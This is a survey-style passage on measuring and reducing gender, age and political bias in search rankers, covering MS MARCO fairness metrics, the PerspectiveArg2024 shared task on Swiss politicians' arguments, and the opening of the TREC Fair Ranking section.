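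Rank Bias (RaB) is the average difference between the male and female magnitudes in the top $t$ passages. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) takes the order into account by averaging RaB over the top one, the top two and so on, down to the top $t$:

$$\text{RaB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(mag^m(d_i)-mag^f(d_i)\right),\qquad \text{ARaB}_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\text{RaB}_x$$

A model's score is the average over all queries, and a positive score means that the results lean male.

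Suppose the first of three passages contains "he" three times, the second has no gendered words, and the third contains "she" twice and "her" once. With natural logarithms, the first has a male magnitude of 1.10 and the third a female magnitude of 0.69. RaB for all three passages is (1.10 − 0.69) / 3, or 0.14. RaB is 1.10 for the top passage alone and 0.55 for the top two, so ARaB, the mean of the three values, is 0.59. In the Boolean version, RaB is 0 because one passage is male and one is female, but ARaB is 0.5 because the male passage comes first.

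ARaB depends heavily on the top result. In a list of ten, the first passage has about 29 times the weight of the tenth, compared with 3.5 times under DCG's logarithmic weights.

These are the results for the top ten passages:

| Model | Word-count ARaB | Boolean ARaB | Boolean RaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| KNRM | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
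| PACRR | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| BERT-Base | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| BERT-Large | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.052 |

Every model showed a male bias, and the neural models showed a stronger one than BM25 in all but a few of 96 comparisons across models, cut-offs and versions of the measure. BERT-Base had a word-count ARaB about a third higher than BM25's, but it was also much better at finding the right passage, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.342 against 0.192.

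The Boolean RaB is the easiest score to interpret. The share of top-ten passages with a male word exceeds the share with a female word by 3.9 percentage points for BM25 and 5.6 points for BERT-Base. On a page of ten results, the male surplus is 0.39 passages with BM25 and 0.56 with BERT-Base, so switching to BERT-Base adds about one passage to the surplus every six pages. Rekabsaz and Schedl call all the models "strongly biased toward male", which seems too strong for differences of this size.

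### What the scores miss

RaB and ARaB do not correct for gender imbalance in the corpus, as Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge. If MS MARCO contains more male words than female ones, a random selection of its passages will tend to as well. The scores can show that BERT's results favour male words more than BM25's do on the same corpus, but not that either model amplifies the corpus's imbalance.

Averaging signed scores can also hide stereotypes, as it does in image retrieval, because results that lean towards women cancel out those that lean towards men. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, Fabris, Purpura and colleagues instead use the gender associations in word embeddings to measure how far a search engine supports stereotypes.

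Word lists misclassify some passages. Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, give the example of a nine-year-old patient who comes to a clinic with "his mother". The passage is about a boy, but a word count treats it as neutral because it contains words for both genders. They instead asked language models to label each passage male, female or neutral, and built a new measure from the exposure of each class. They report closer agreement with human labels than older measures, but their figure is 58.77% for short texts written for bias research and only 18.51% for real MS MARCO passages. The labelling model may also introduce its own stereotypes. Like the word lists, this method leaves out anyone who is neither a woman nor a man.

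Another problem is that Rekabsaz and Schedl selected queries for how gendered their results were, so ordinary queries would probably produce less gendered results. They sorted a larger set of queries by RaB under each of the seven models and pooled those whose results leaned furthest towards women or men. The workers then removed the queries that were themselves gendered, which left 1,765.

### Measuring balance

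Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, proposed a measure called NFaiRR, short for normalised fairness of retrieval results. It starts from the neutrality of each passage. If a passage has $m$ male and $f$ female words, and the target is equal shares, its neutrality is

$$\omega(d)=1-\frac{|m-f|}{m+f}$$

A passage with six female and four male words scores 0.8, and a passage with words for only one gender scores 0, but passages with at most one gendered word count as fully neutral and score 1. The researchers extended the word lists to 158 entries per gender, including first names.

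NFaiRR adds up the neutrality of the top passages, weighted by position as in DCG. It then divides the sum by the highest value that any ordering of a larger set of candidates could achieve. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum for a ranking of those candidates. To separate the ranker's effect from the corpus's, Rekabsaz and colleagues also calculated the expected score for a random order of the same candidates.

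The test covered 215 of the 1,765 queries, chosen because two experts agreed that a gender imbalance in the results would be socially harmful. A random order of BM25's top 200 passages scored 0.948 for neutrality, where higher is more neutral. BM25's own order scored 0.786, and two small BERT rerankers scored 0.852 and 0.854. All three rankers returned less neutral results than the random order, which looks like clear amplification of gender imbalance.

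However, the way the queries were chosen may explain much of this gap. Each was included because at least one model's top ten leaned strongly towards one gender, so the top ten would look less neutral than the other candidates even if the lean were accidental. Rekabsaz and colleagues also tested 30 queries from another benchmark that had not been selected this way. On these, BM25 scored 0.984 and the random order 0.987, while the BERT models scored 0.967 and 0.974. The evidence that rankers amplify the imbalance among their candidates is therefore much weaker for ordinary queries.

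NFaiRR has a flaw of its own, which Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations*. Because it scores each passage separately, a page with two passages about female footballers and two about male ones gets zero, just like a page with four about men. Their alternative, TExFAIR, measures the balance of the whole page. For each gender $g$, it adds up the attention its words receive:

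$$E_g=\sum_{r}\frac{n_{g,r}/|d_r|}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $n_{g,r}$ is the number of words for that gender in the passage at position $r$, and $|d_r|$ is the passage's length. With equal shares as the target, the score is

$$\text{TExFAIR}=1-\frac{|E_m-E_f|}{E_m+E_f}\cdot D$$

where $D$ is the share of position weight that goes to passages with any gendered words. Without $D$, a single "he" on a page of otherwise neutral passages would give the worst possible score.

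The table shows the measures for the three-passage example and for a page on which the last passage instead contains "he" twice and "him" once. The calculations assume passages of equal length and enough neutral candidates to fill the page.

| Measure | Mixed page | Male page | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count RaB | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Word-count ARaB | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Boolean RaB | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
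| NFaiRR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| TExFAIR | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1 |

All of these measures give a perfect score to a page that never mentions gender. A ranker can therefore improve its score by returning fewer passages about people, even if its results mention women no more often than before.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. BM25 was among the least biased models in the first experiment, but Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, found it the least fair of eleven rankers on the same queries. BM25 scored 0.723 on NFaiRR, while the ten neural models scored 0.770 to 0.799. The gap was much smaller on TExFAIR, where BM25 scored 0.748 and the neural models scored 0.752 to 0.773. Across individual queries, the two measures correlated at only 0.34 to 0.55.

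Both findings can be true. Suppose one ranker returns three male, three female and four neutral passages, and another returns two male, one female and seven neutral ones. The first has a Boolean RaB of 0, but only 40% of its passages are neutral. The second leans male, with a RaB of 0.1, but 70% of its passages are neutral. NFaiRR would generally rate the second as fairer, while RaB would rate the first as fairer. The choice of queries may also put BM25 at a disadvantage, because it was based partly on BM25's rankings but not on those of most of the newer models.

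Abolghasemi also tested how strongly the rankers react to gender. He swapped the gendered words and names throughout the corpus, so that "son" became "daughter", and ranked the passages again. An overlap score, where 1 means identical lists, measured how much the top results changed. On one set of queries, the overlap was 0.973 for BM25 and 0.951 to 0.960 for three neural rerankers. On another set, all four were between 0.971 and 0.976. BM25 produced the least balanced pages but reacted to gender no more than the neural models did. The swap leaves words such as "nurse" unchanged, so this test can miss learned stereotypes.

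### Possible sources of the bias

Pretrained embeddings are the best-supported source of gender bias inside the rankers. Rekabsaz and Schedl trained each of the four older networks twice, once starting from GloVe embeddings and once from random ones. GloVe increased the bias or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. For PACRR, word-count ARaB in the top ten was 0.104 with GloVe and 0.085 without it. For ConvKNRM, it was lower with GloVe, at 0.066 compared with 0.075. The networks that started from random embeddings still showed a male bias, so GloVe can't be the only cause.

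Rankers also learn from relevance labels. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, trained a classifier to sort MS MARCO queries by gender, with about 86% accuracy. They took 1,405 queries about women, 1,405 about men and 1,405 about neither, and analysed the passages that human judges had labelled relevant. For this they used LIWC, a tool that counts words linked to emotions, motives and other psychological categories. Passages for queries about women had more words for anxiety and sadness, while those for queries about men had more for anger, achievement and power. They conclude that the labels contain stereotypes, which rankers may then learn.

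Queries about women and men also differ in topic, so the comparison does not show that the judges were biased. The female queries used to train the classifier include "earliest pregnancy symptoms", and a good answer to that query will probably mention worries more often than a good answer about a Roman king. To detect biased labelling, researchers would have to compare the passages that judges chose with equally good ones they rejected for the same query. The relevant passages for neutral queries leaned towards neither gender, so the labels are a doubtful explanation for the male lean in the first experiment, which used only neutral queries.

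Relevance judges may prefer passages that match a gender stereotype, and testing this requires documents that differ only in gender. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2023) provides such documents for 118 neutral queries on topics such as careers, child care and appearance. Each query has one relevant and one irrelevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions, for a total of 708 documents. For "how to become ceo", the relevant document's title is a question about what enables "some men", "some women" or "some people" to become CEOs, depending on the version. One researcher wrote the queries, and Krieg and colleagues warn that they reflect Western stereotypes.

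In *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?*, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022) showed American online workers documents for six of these queries. Fifty people rated each document's relevance from 0 to 3. Among the relevant documents, the version that matched the stereotype got the higher average rating for five of the six queries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was for "how to easily clean at home", where the female version scored 2.10 and the male version 1.76 (p = 0.053).

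The only significant difference was for an irrelevant document about being underweight, shown for the query "what is considered plus size". The male version scored higher (p = 0.048), the opposite of what the stereotype would predict. With 12 comparisons, chance would produce at least one significant difference nearly half the time. The paper nevertheless concludes that biased results influence people's judgements, "especially in female-related categories". The results are too weak to support this, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

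### Gender inside a dense retriever

In August 2026, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff used Grep-BiasIR in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* to find out which parts of a dense retriever respond to gender. This kind of retriever first gives each word, or part of a word, an input embedding, then passes these embeddings through several layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between words. Finally, the retriever produces one embedding for the whole document. Three of the five models studied take this embedding from a marker at the start of the text, and the other two average over all the words.

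The researchers used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on two versions of a document, such as a male and a female one, and store its internal values.
2. Run one version again, but replace a single internal value with the stored one from the other version.
3. Measure how far the relevance score moves towards the other version's score. A result of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the replaced value accounts for the whole difference.

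The effect was already present in the input embeddings of the gendered words, as expected, since the two versions differ only in those words. A related method, which follows the effect from one component to the next, traced most of it to five attention heads in the last two layers, with the strongest effects in the final layer. The exception was one model, MiniLM, where the effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

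To confirm that these heads matter, Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with average values. The score differences between versions shrank, especially between male and female ones, but the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions remained. In many of these cases, the neutral version scored differently partly because its neutral word also appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?". The same heads also attended more to query words when a document was relevant, so they carry information about word matches as well as gender.

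The study explains sensitivity to gender but not a preference for men, because its component analysis compared the lower-scoring version with the higher-scoring one regardless of gender. The direction of the bias may depend on the model, as it did in Jouanneau and colleagues' hiring benchmark.

### Remedies and their cost in relevance

In a pilot test, Rekabsaz and colleagues tried to reduce bias by deleting gendered words from queries and passages, but fairness did not improve. Other words in a passage can still reveal whom it is about, and a reader still sees the original text.

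Rekabsaz and colleagues' main remedy was adversarial training, which they used to build a reranker called AdvBert. A BERT reranker turns each query and passage into a joint embedding and calculates a relevance score from it. The researchers added a small classifier that learns to detect from this embedding whether the text is neutral or gendered. As the classifier gets better at this during training, the reranker learns to make it fail while still predicting relevance. A setting controls how strongly the reranker is trained to make the classifier fail.

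At its fairest setting, the larger AdvBert model raised NFaiRR on the 215 queries from 0.854 to 0.931. A reranker that ignored gendered content completely would probably score close to the 0.948 of a random order, so the training removed most of the gap. But nDCG fell from 0.252 to 0.197, a loss of 22%. A milder version raised NFaiRR to 0.900 with no loss in nDCG, which was 0.258. The researchers had to train and compare 80 variants to find it, and with only 215 queries they could have missed a small loss.

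The same training could in principle change only a small add-on module, called an adapter, and leave the original ranker unchanged. An operator could then remove the adapter for queries where gender matters, such as those about pregnancy, but would need a reliable way to recognise such queries.

Other remedies change the training examples. Designers can choose more gendered passages as the irrelevant examples, which teaches the ranker to score such passages lower. This needs no new model design, but it can lower the ranking of good passages about both women and men. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, in *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, instead balance the relevance labels with matched pairs of queries from different genders, so that the ranker trains on comparable examples for each. They report a significant reduction in stereotypical bias without changing the training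 objective. An overview by Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024), *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, treats such changes to the data separately from changes to the embeddings or the training method.

In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) adjusted the bias after training. A Backpack model represents each word by several vectors, called senses, which capture different aspects of its meaning and do not depend on context. The model combines the senses of all the words in a text, using weights that depend on context. To find the senses that carry gender, they compared pairs of words such as "he" and "she". If the two words' vectors for a sense point in nearly opposite directions, that sense separates the genders clearly. They then weakened the two most gender-sensitive senses by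 multiplying them by a number below 1.

With a multiplier of 0.5, word-count ARaB in the top ten fell from 0.064 to 0.056, and Boolean RaB fell from 0.047 to 0.039. Both reductions are small; the second amounts to removing one passage from the male surplus about every 12 pages. Ranking quality also fell only slightly, with mean reciprocal rank dropping about 3%, from 0.334 to 0.325.

Even without the correction, the Backpack ranker was about as biased as BM25, which had an ARaB of 0.063, so neural rankers aren't always more biased than BM25. It is unclear whether the Backpack design is the reason, because Afzali and colleagues trained an ordinary GPT-2 ranker of the same size for comparison but reported only its relevance, not its bias. The first experiment used the same queries but different BM25 settings, and its ARaB for BM25 was 0.076, so ARaB values from different papers aren't directly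 comparable.

Steering changes a model's internal values while it runs. Chen and colleagues calculated the average difference between the values for male and female versions of documents, then added a multiple of it to the input embeddings or to the outputs of the late attention heads. At the attention heads, the direction of steering determined whether the male or female versions were favoured. At the input embeddings, steering in either direction reduced the gap between the versions. The researchers note that this may be because steering adds noise that drowns out the gender difference, which could also blur differences in relevance. They tested steering on 100 documents and did not measure how it affects the ranking of relevant documents.

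| Remedy | Change in bias | Change in nDCG, top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBert, mild | NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.900 | 0.252 to 0.258 |
| AdvBert, fairest | NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.931 | 0.252 to 0.197 |
| Backpack, multiplier 0.5 | ARaB from 0.064 to 0.056 | 0.402 to 0.395 |
| Steering of attention heads | scores shift towards either gender | not measured |

The rows show the loss from each remedy relative to its own starting point. They can't be used to determine which remedy is best, because the studies used different bias measures and query sets.

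Removing gender information from a ranker can also make its results less relevant, because the ranker uses some of that information to judge relevance. For a query about heart attack symptoms in women, the words "women" and "her" help identify the right passage. If training removes gender information from the embeddings, the ranker can no longer easily tell that passage from one about men. The attention heads in the 2026 study show the same overlap, since weakening their response to gender may also weaken their response to matching words.

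Gendered words can help a ranker judge relevance even when the query is gender-neutral. A passage full of "he" or "she" is often about a particular person, while someone who asks what a governor does probably wants a general explanation. A ranker that can't use gendered words may mix biographies with explanations.

Published figures may therefore understate the loss of relevance in some searches. Rekabsaz and colleagues measured AdvBert's loss only on neutral queries, where gender should matter least. Afzali and colleagues used the general MS MARCO test queries, which include gendered ones, but reported only a single average. To detect the loss, a study would need to report relevance separately for queries about women and about men.

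## Retrieving political arguments by age, gender and political attitude

A ranking of texts can favour a group through the authors it selects as well as through the people the texts mention. Suppose someone searches for arguments about raising the retirement age, and all ten results come from politicians under 35. Each argument may be sound, but the reader learns little about how people close to retirement see the change. Researchers need to know who wrote each argument to measure this bias, and few collections record that information.

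Falk, Waldis and Gurevych (2024), in *Overview of PerpectiveArg2024*, describe one that does. They built it for a shared task, a competition in which teams develop systems for the same data and the organisers score the results.

### Word associations in online debates

Earlier research looked for social bias in collections of arguments by measuring which words people use near the names of different groups. In *Argument from Old Man's View*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020) trained separate word embeddings on three collections of English online debates, a common source for argument search systems. The collections were posts from debate.org, posts from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions) and the Internet Argument Corpus, which combines several smaller sites.

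They measured associations with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which compares four lists of words. For example, lists $A$ and $B$ hold male and female names, while lists $X$ and $Y$ hold words about careers and families. For each career or family word, $s$ is its average similarity to the male names minus its average similarity to the female names. The score is

$$\frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ over } X-\text{mean of } s \text{ over } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over both lists}}$$

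A positive score means that career words lean more towards male names than family words do. For comparison, the last column gives scores for embeddings trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

| Association tested | Internet Argument Corpus | ChangeMyView | debate.org | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | −0.34 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.87 |
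| Science with male words, arts with female words | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant ones | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's names with unpleasant ones | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1.25 |

Spliethöver and Wachsmuth conclude that all three collections are biased, mostly in favour of men with European-American names. Most scores support this, but the link between men and careers was reversed in the Internet Argument Corpus. The debates scored lower than Common Crawl in 20 of 21 comparisons, so arguments don't seem to be more stereotyped than other web text. However, smaller collections produce noisier embeddings, which may hide some associations.

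Spliethöver and Wachsmuth also compared groups of writers on debate.org, where users can state their gender, ethnicity and age. The link between men and careers was stronger in posts by men (0.77) than in posts by women (0.13). But the link between men and mathematics was stronger in posts by women (1.05) than in posts by men (0.84), so neither gender's posts were consistently more biased.

WEAT scores can't show how many arguments each group wrote or which ones a search would return. The text in a collection could associate men with science even if women had written most of the arguments.

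### Arguments by Swiss politicians

The arguments in the shared task come from SmartVote, a Swiss website that recommends candidates to voters. Politicians and voters fill in a questionnaire, and politicians can add comments explaining why they support or oppose a proposal. Falk and colleagues took comments from the 2019 and 2023 national elections and dropped those shorter than 50 characters. This left about 41,000 arguments by 3,800 politicians on 266 issues, in German, French and Italian.

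Each issue is a query, and an argument counts as relevant if its author wrote it about that issue. These labels are reliable, but they are crude because a weak argument counts as much as a strong one.

The data include each author's gender, age group, marital status, religious denomination, most important political issues, and whether they live in a city or the countryside. Political attitude combines a left-right scale with a conservative-liberal one. SmartVote calculates both from the questionnaire, so attitude reflects the positions politicians take rather than how they describe themselves. Men, married people and people from the countryside are majority groups in the data.

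The teams had to handle three scenarios:

- **Plain:** the query contains only the issue.
- **Explicit:** the query also names one characteristic, such as age 18–34, and every argument comes with its author's profile. Only arguments by authors with that characteristic count as relevant.
- **Implicit:** the query names a characteristic, but the arguments have no profiles. The system has to infer from the wording who probably wrote them.

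The implicit scenario is closest to ordinary search, since web pages seldom state their author's age or politics.

Falk and colleagues tested the systems on 15 issues from 2019 and 62 from 2023, none of which appeared in the training data. For another test, 22 online workers read 20 arguments on each of 27 issues and chose those that seemed relevant to them. In this test, the characteristic in the query describes the reader instead of the author.

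### Scoring variety and proportion

The organisers scored relevance with nDCG and variety with a modified version called α-nDCG, which gives less credit for each further argument from the same group. With one group per argument, the unnormalised score is

$$\alpha\text{-DCG}=\sum_i\frac{rel_i\,(1-\alpha)^{n_i}}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $rel_i$ is 1 if the argument at position $i$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $n_i$ is the number of relevant arguments above it from the same group. Dividing by the best possible value gives α-nDCG. With $\alpha=0$ the score is ordinary nDCG. With the common setting of 0.5, the second argument from a group earns half the credit and the third a quarter. Falk and colleagues calculated it separately for each characteristic and averaged the results.

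α-nDCG ignores how large each group is in the corpus, so the organisers also used NDKL, the divergence measure that LinkedIn applied to recruiting, with each group's share of the corpus as the target. The table compares the two for five relevant arguments from a corpus in which men wrote 80%. Higher is better for α-nDCG, and lower is better for NDKL.

| Authors, from the top | α-nDCG | NDKL |
|---|---|---|
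| man, woman, man, woman, man | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| man, man, man, man, woman | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| woman, woman, woman, woman, man | 0.86 | 1.51 |
| man, man, man, man, man | 0.69 | 0.22 |

α-nDCG gives the same score to a page with four men and a page with four women, so it can't detect whether a system favours the majority. It gives the highest score to an alternating list, in which women have twice their share of the corpus. NDKL detects the surplus of women easily, but it hardly separates a page with no women from a balanced one.

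Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, found the same weakness when they compared such measures on arguments for and against a claim. They calculated scores for all 32 possible orders of five arguments. When one side had four times as many relevant arguments as the other, the normalised divergence was 0.15 for a page with only the larger side and 1.00 for a page with only the smaller side. α-nDCG and the divergence agreed well when the two sides were equally common, but hardly at all when one was four times as common.

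They also scored 21 real systems from a 2020 competition on 49 controversial topics. When two systems were compared, the one that scored better on relevance also scored better on divergence in only about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Choosing the system with the best relevance score is therefore a poor way to find the one with the most proportional mix of arguments.

### Scores in the competition

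The winning team, twente-bms-nlp, averaged an nDCG of 70.7 out of 100 over the three scenarios and three tests. The organisers' baseline, which used the dense sentence retriever SBERT without any training for this task, averaged 44.5. The organisers ran BM25 only in the plain scenario, where it averaged 58.5. Its overall average is only 19.5 because the explicit and implicit scenarios are counted as zero.

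The overall average hides large differences between the scenarios. Günzler, Sevgili and colleagues (2024), in *Sövereign at PerpectiveArg2024*, who came second, list the results separately. These are the nDCG scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scenario | System | 2019 issues | 2023 issues | Readers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | twente-bms-nlp | 0.987 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Plain | SBERT | 0.986 | 0.855 | 0.637 |
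| Explicit | twente-bms-nlp | 0.895 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Explicit | SBERT | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.406 |
| Implicit | twente-bms-nlp | 0.203 | 0.149 | 0.655 |
| Implicit | SBERT | 0.202 | 0.136 | 0.409 |

In the implicit scenario, the systems could hardly identify an author's group from the text. On the 2019 issues, 98% of SBERT's results in the plain scenario were on topic, but only 20% of its results in the implicit scenario were both on topic and from the requested group. If a system ignored the group, its proportion of correct results would be about the same as the group's average share of the on-topic arguments. The best system on this test scored 0.213, so it probably did only slightly better than a system that ignored the group.

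In the readers' test, twente-bms-nlp was far ahead in the implicit scenario too. It had a similar lead in the plain scenario, so the advantage probably came mostly from finding the right issue.

The two best systems departed somewhat further from the corpus shares than the SBERT baseline. On a common scale, the average divergence was 0.167 for twente-bms-nlp, 0.159 for Günzler and colleagues and 0.136 for SBERT. The organisers' summary table gives percentages for some systems and fractions for others, which makes SBERT look about a hundred times fairer than the winner.

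Most of the extra divergence arose in the explicit scenario, where the winner averaged 0.201 and SBERT 0.142. In the implicit scenario, the averages were 0.145 and 0.135. Some of the extra divergence may come from retrieving the right authors. If a query is for left-wing authors, and women make up a larger share of that group than of the whole corpus, a correct results page will also contain a larger share of women.

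Across the results, the divergence had a correlation of only 0.13 with relevance and diversity. Falk and colleagues write that the ideal would be −1, because a perfect system would have high relevance and no divergence, but there is little reason to expect such a close link. When hundreds of politicians have written about an issue, a system can fill its top 20 with relevant arguments from almost any mix of authors. NDKL also ignores relevance, so a system can score well with off-topic arguments.

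### What the teams tried

In the explicit scenario, the simplest and most effective step was to discard every argument whose author did not have the requested characteristic. Most teams did this, then ranked the rest by topic. The SBERT baseline added the profile to the text of each argument before calculating its embedding, which hardly helped, apparently because a few words about the author change an embedding much less than the argument itself does. Saha and Srihari (2024), in *Turiya at PerpectiveArg2024*, used the filter and scored 0.71 for the top four results on the 2019 issues, compared with 0.22 for SBERT.

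The winning team used another filter that would not work in ordinary search. The corpus still contained the training arguments, but the test issues were all new, so the team could safely remove any argument that was relevant to a training issue. In the readers' test, this filter left only a few thousand of more than 20,000 candidates, which probably explains much of the team's lead there. The team also reranked its top 50 results.

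Mixtral, an open language model, contributed little to the rankings. Günzler and colleagues asked it to rate 50 candidate arguments for each query. They then trained a logistic regression to combine these ratings with SBERT's similarity scores, the frequency of the argument's topic among the top results and, in the explicit scenario, whether the author matched the requested group. In that scenario, the author match received 48% of the weight and Mixtral's rating 5%. In the implicit scenario, asking Mixtral directly how well each argument fitted the requested group raised nDCG on the development data by less than 0.01.

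Teams also tried to identify groups by their writing style. GESIS-DSM found that stylistic features distinguished groups better than the meaning of the text, and Falk and colleagues conclude that the differences are more stylistic than semantic. The scores provide little support for this conclusion. In the implicit scenario, GESIS-DSM matched the SBERT baseline on the 2019 issues (0.202) and barely exceeded it on the 2023 issues (0.139 compared with 0.136).

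GESIS-DSM and XFACT Team0331 both used a language model to write reference arguments, then looked for real ones with similar embeddings. In *XFACT Team0331 at PerspectiveArg2024*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2024) generated ten arguments for and ten against each proposal. They grouped the real arguments around these 20 and gave small groups of arguments a better chance of contributing to the results. Without this step, α-nDCG for the top four fell from 0.625 to 0.557 on the development data, but the divergence hardly changed, from 0.151 to 0.158.

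Kang and colleagues take the change in divergence as evidence that their method accounts for the demographic profiles of the arguments' authors. A difference of 0.007 is too small to show this. The higher α-nDCG may partly reflect better relevance, which the measure also rewards, and people with similar demographic profiles can still write a varied set of arguments.

Another approach changes how the system compares embeddings. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) project the embeddings of the query and the candidates onto the embedding of the requested perspective, such as "opposes the claim". The similarity score then depends more on stance and less on the shared topic. This method needs no further training and outperformed the other methods they tested. It may be less useful for age or gender, because readers can usually tell an argument's stance from its text but not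 its author's age.

### Comparison with random draws

NDKL can't show whether a ranking adds to an imbalance among the arguments that fit the query. Falk and colleagues tested this for the top 20 arguments in the implicit scenario. For each query, they drew 20 on-topic arguments at random ten times, averaged the number from each group, and compared these averages with the system's top 20. If men wrote an average of 14 arguments in the random draws and 15 in the system's top 20, the ranking amplifies the male majority by one argument.

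Most systems, including SBERT, reduced the gender imbalance, but never by more than 5 percentage points, so men remained far over-represented. One team slightly increased the imbalance on the 2019 issues.

This small reduction isn't strong evidence that the systems correct for gender. Queries in the implicit scenario include a characteristic, so if some specify women and the system responds even slightly, the share of women will rise. The 2019 test also had only 15 issues, so a few unusual ones could shift an average by a fraction of an argument.

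All the systems amplified the existing tilt towards younger authors, especially on the 2023 issues, where they returned fewer older authors than the random draws did. On the 2019 issues, authors aged 50–64 appeared less often than those aged 35–49, although the two groups are about equally common in the corpus. The systems also performed worst for the 50–64 group, measured by nDCG relative to the random draws. The evidence for an age bias is therefore more convincing than the evidence for a change in gender balance. But all the submitted systems used SBERT to retrieve their first candidates, so their agreement may reflect a bias in one model.

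The experiment doesn't show why younger politicians' arguments rank higher. Younger politicians may use words closer to the official wording of the proposals, or SBERT may have learned from text that younger people wrote. Researchers could test the first explanation by rewriting older politicians' arguments in the style of younger politicians, with the content unchanged, and ranking them again.

Falk and colleagues analyse only age and gender in detail. A short appendix adds results for political attitude, which show no consistent advantage for left or right. In both years, the systems strengthened the imbalance for left-wing conservatives. They over-represented conservatives from the political centre in 2019 and under-represented them in 2023, which Falk and colleagues attribute to the change of issues. For residence, the systems differed in 2019, but in 2023 all of them reduced the surplus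 of authors from the countryside.

A balanced corpus can also isolate the effect of the ranking. Zhao and colleagues used a collection with equal numbers of arguments for and against each claim, and queries that didn't ask for either side. Supporting arguments made up 56% to 66% of the relevant results, depending on the model. Supporting arguments probably share more wording with the claim than opposing ones do, so a model that measures similarity will tend to rank them higher. The models also favoured right-wing outlets in a balanced collection of news.

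### Proportional or equal shares

Under both NDKL and the random draws, a ranking is fair if each group appears in proportion to its existing share. Falk and colleagues question this because the majority will then always fill most of the page, and they suggest equal shares as an alternative. Their measures of variety and fairness already conflict, since α-nDCG favours an even mix and NDKL favours a proportional one.

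Proportional shares are a reasonable target for a voter who wants to know what the candidates think. If two-thirds of the authors on an issue are men, a results page with half its arguments from women gives each woman's argument twice the chance of appearing as each man's. A proportional page also lets the voter see which groups contributed the most arguments.

Equal shares suit a reader who wants to understand the range of views. Twenty similar arguments from the largest group add little after the first few, and a minority may raise a point that nobody else does. But, as with pictures of parliaments, a page can't balance every characteristic at once, because two genders, four age groups and nine political attitudes already make 72 combinations. Equal shares could also give the few people in a very small group a large part of every page.

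Neither target guarantees a variety of arguments. If women and men give the same reasons for a proposal, changing their shares of the results affects whose arguments are shown but gives the reader no new reasons.

In the readers' test, people tended to choose arguments by politicians who shared their political attitude and priorities. Age and gender mattered less. A system that learned from these choices would mostly show people views they already hold. Falk and colleagues suggest matching a reader's political attitude while varying the politicians' gender, age and education. This might introduce readers to new experiences, but not to the opposing political views that the organisers also want them to compare.

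### A sample of Swiss politicians

The results come only from Switzerland, where, as Falk and colleagues point out, people called "liberal" or "left" may think differently from people with the same labels in the United States. The comments come from politicians who chose to write them for voters. Their style is probably more uniform than that of the general public, which could make it harder to infer their age or gender from the text. The readers' test had only 22 participants, who covered four of the nine political attitudes.

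The study is hard to repeat elsewhere because few collections contain the necessary information. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of who judges whether an argument is good. It reviews 103 datasets, over 85% of which include English. The creators of 45 datasets gave no information about the people who judged the arguments, and only three datasets recorded the judges' political views. If most judges are young and highly educated, a ranking model trained on their labels may rank arguments higher when they appeal to people like them.

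More detailed records would also create risks. In the notes accompanying the data, Falk, Waldis and Gurevych (2024) warn that others could use it to infer authors' personal characteristics or to manipulate votes. They anonymised the data and share it only on request, for research. A system that did well in the implicit scenario would pose a similar risk, because it could estimate a stranger's age, religion or politics from a few sentences.

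## Ranking Wikipedia articles in the TREC fairness evaluations

Few text collections record who wrote each text, but volunteers label the subjects of Wikipedia articles, including the gender of people in biographies. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used these labels to test whether rankings can be both relevant and fair. The organisers supply a corpus and queries, then score the rankings that teams submit. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, TREC's Fair Ranking Track began in 2019 with academic papers and moved to Wikipedia in 2021.

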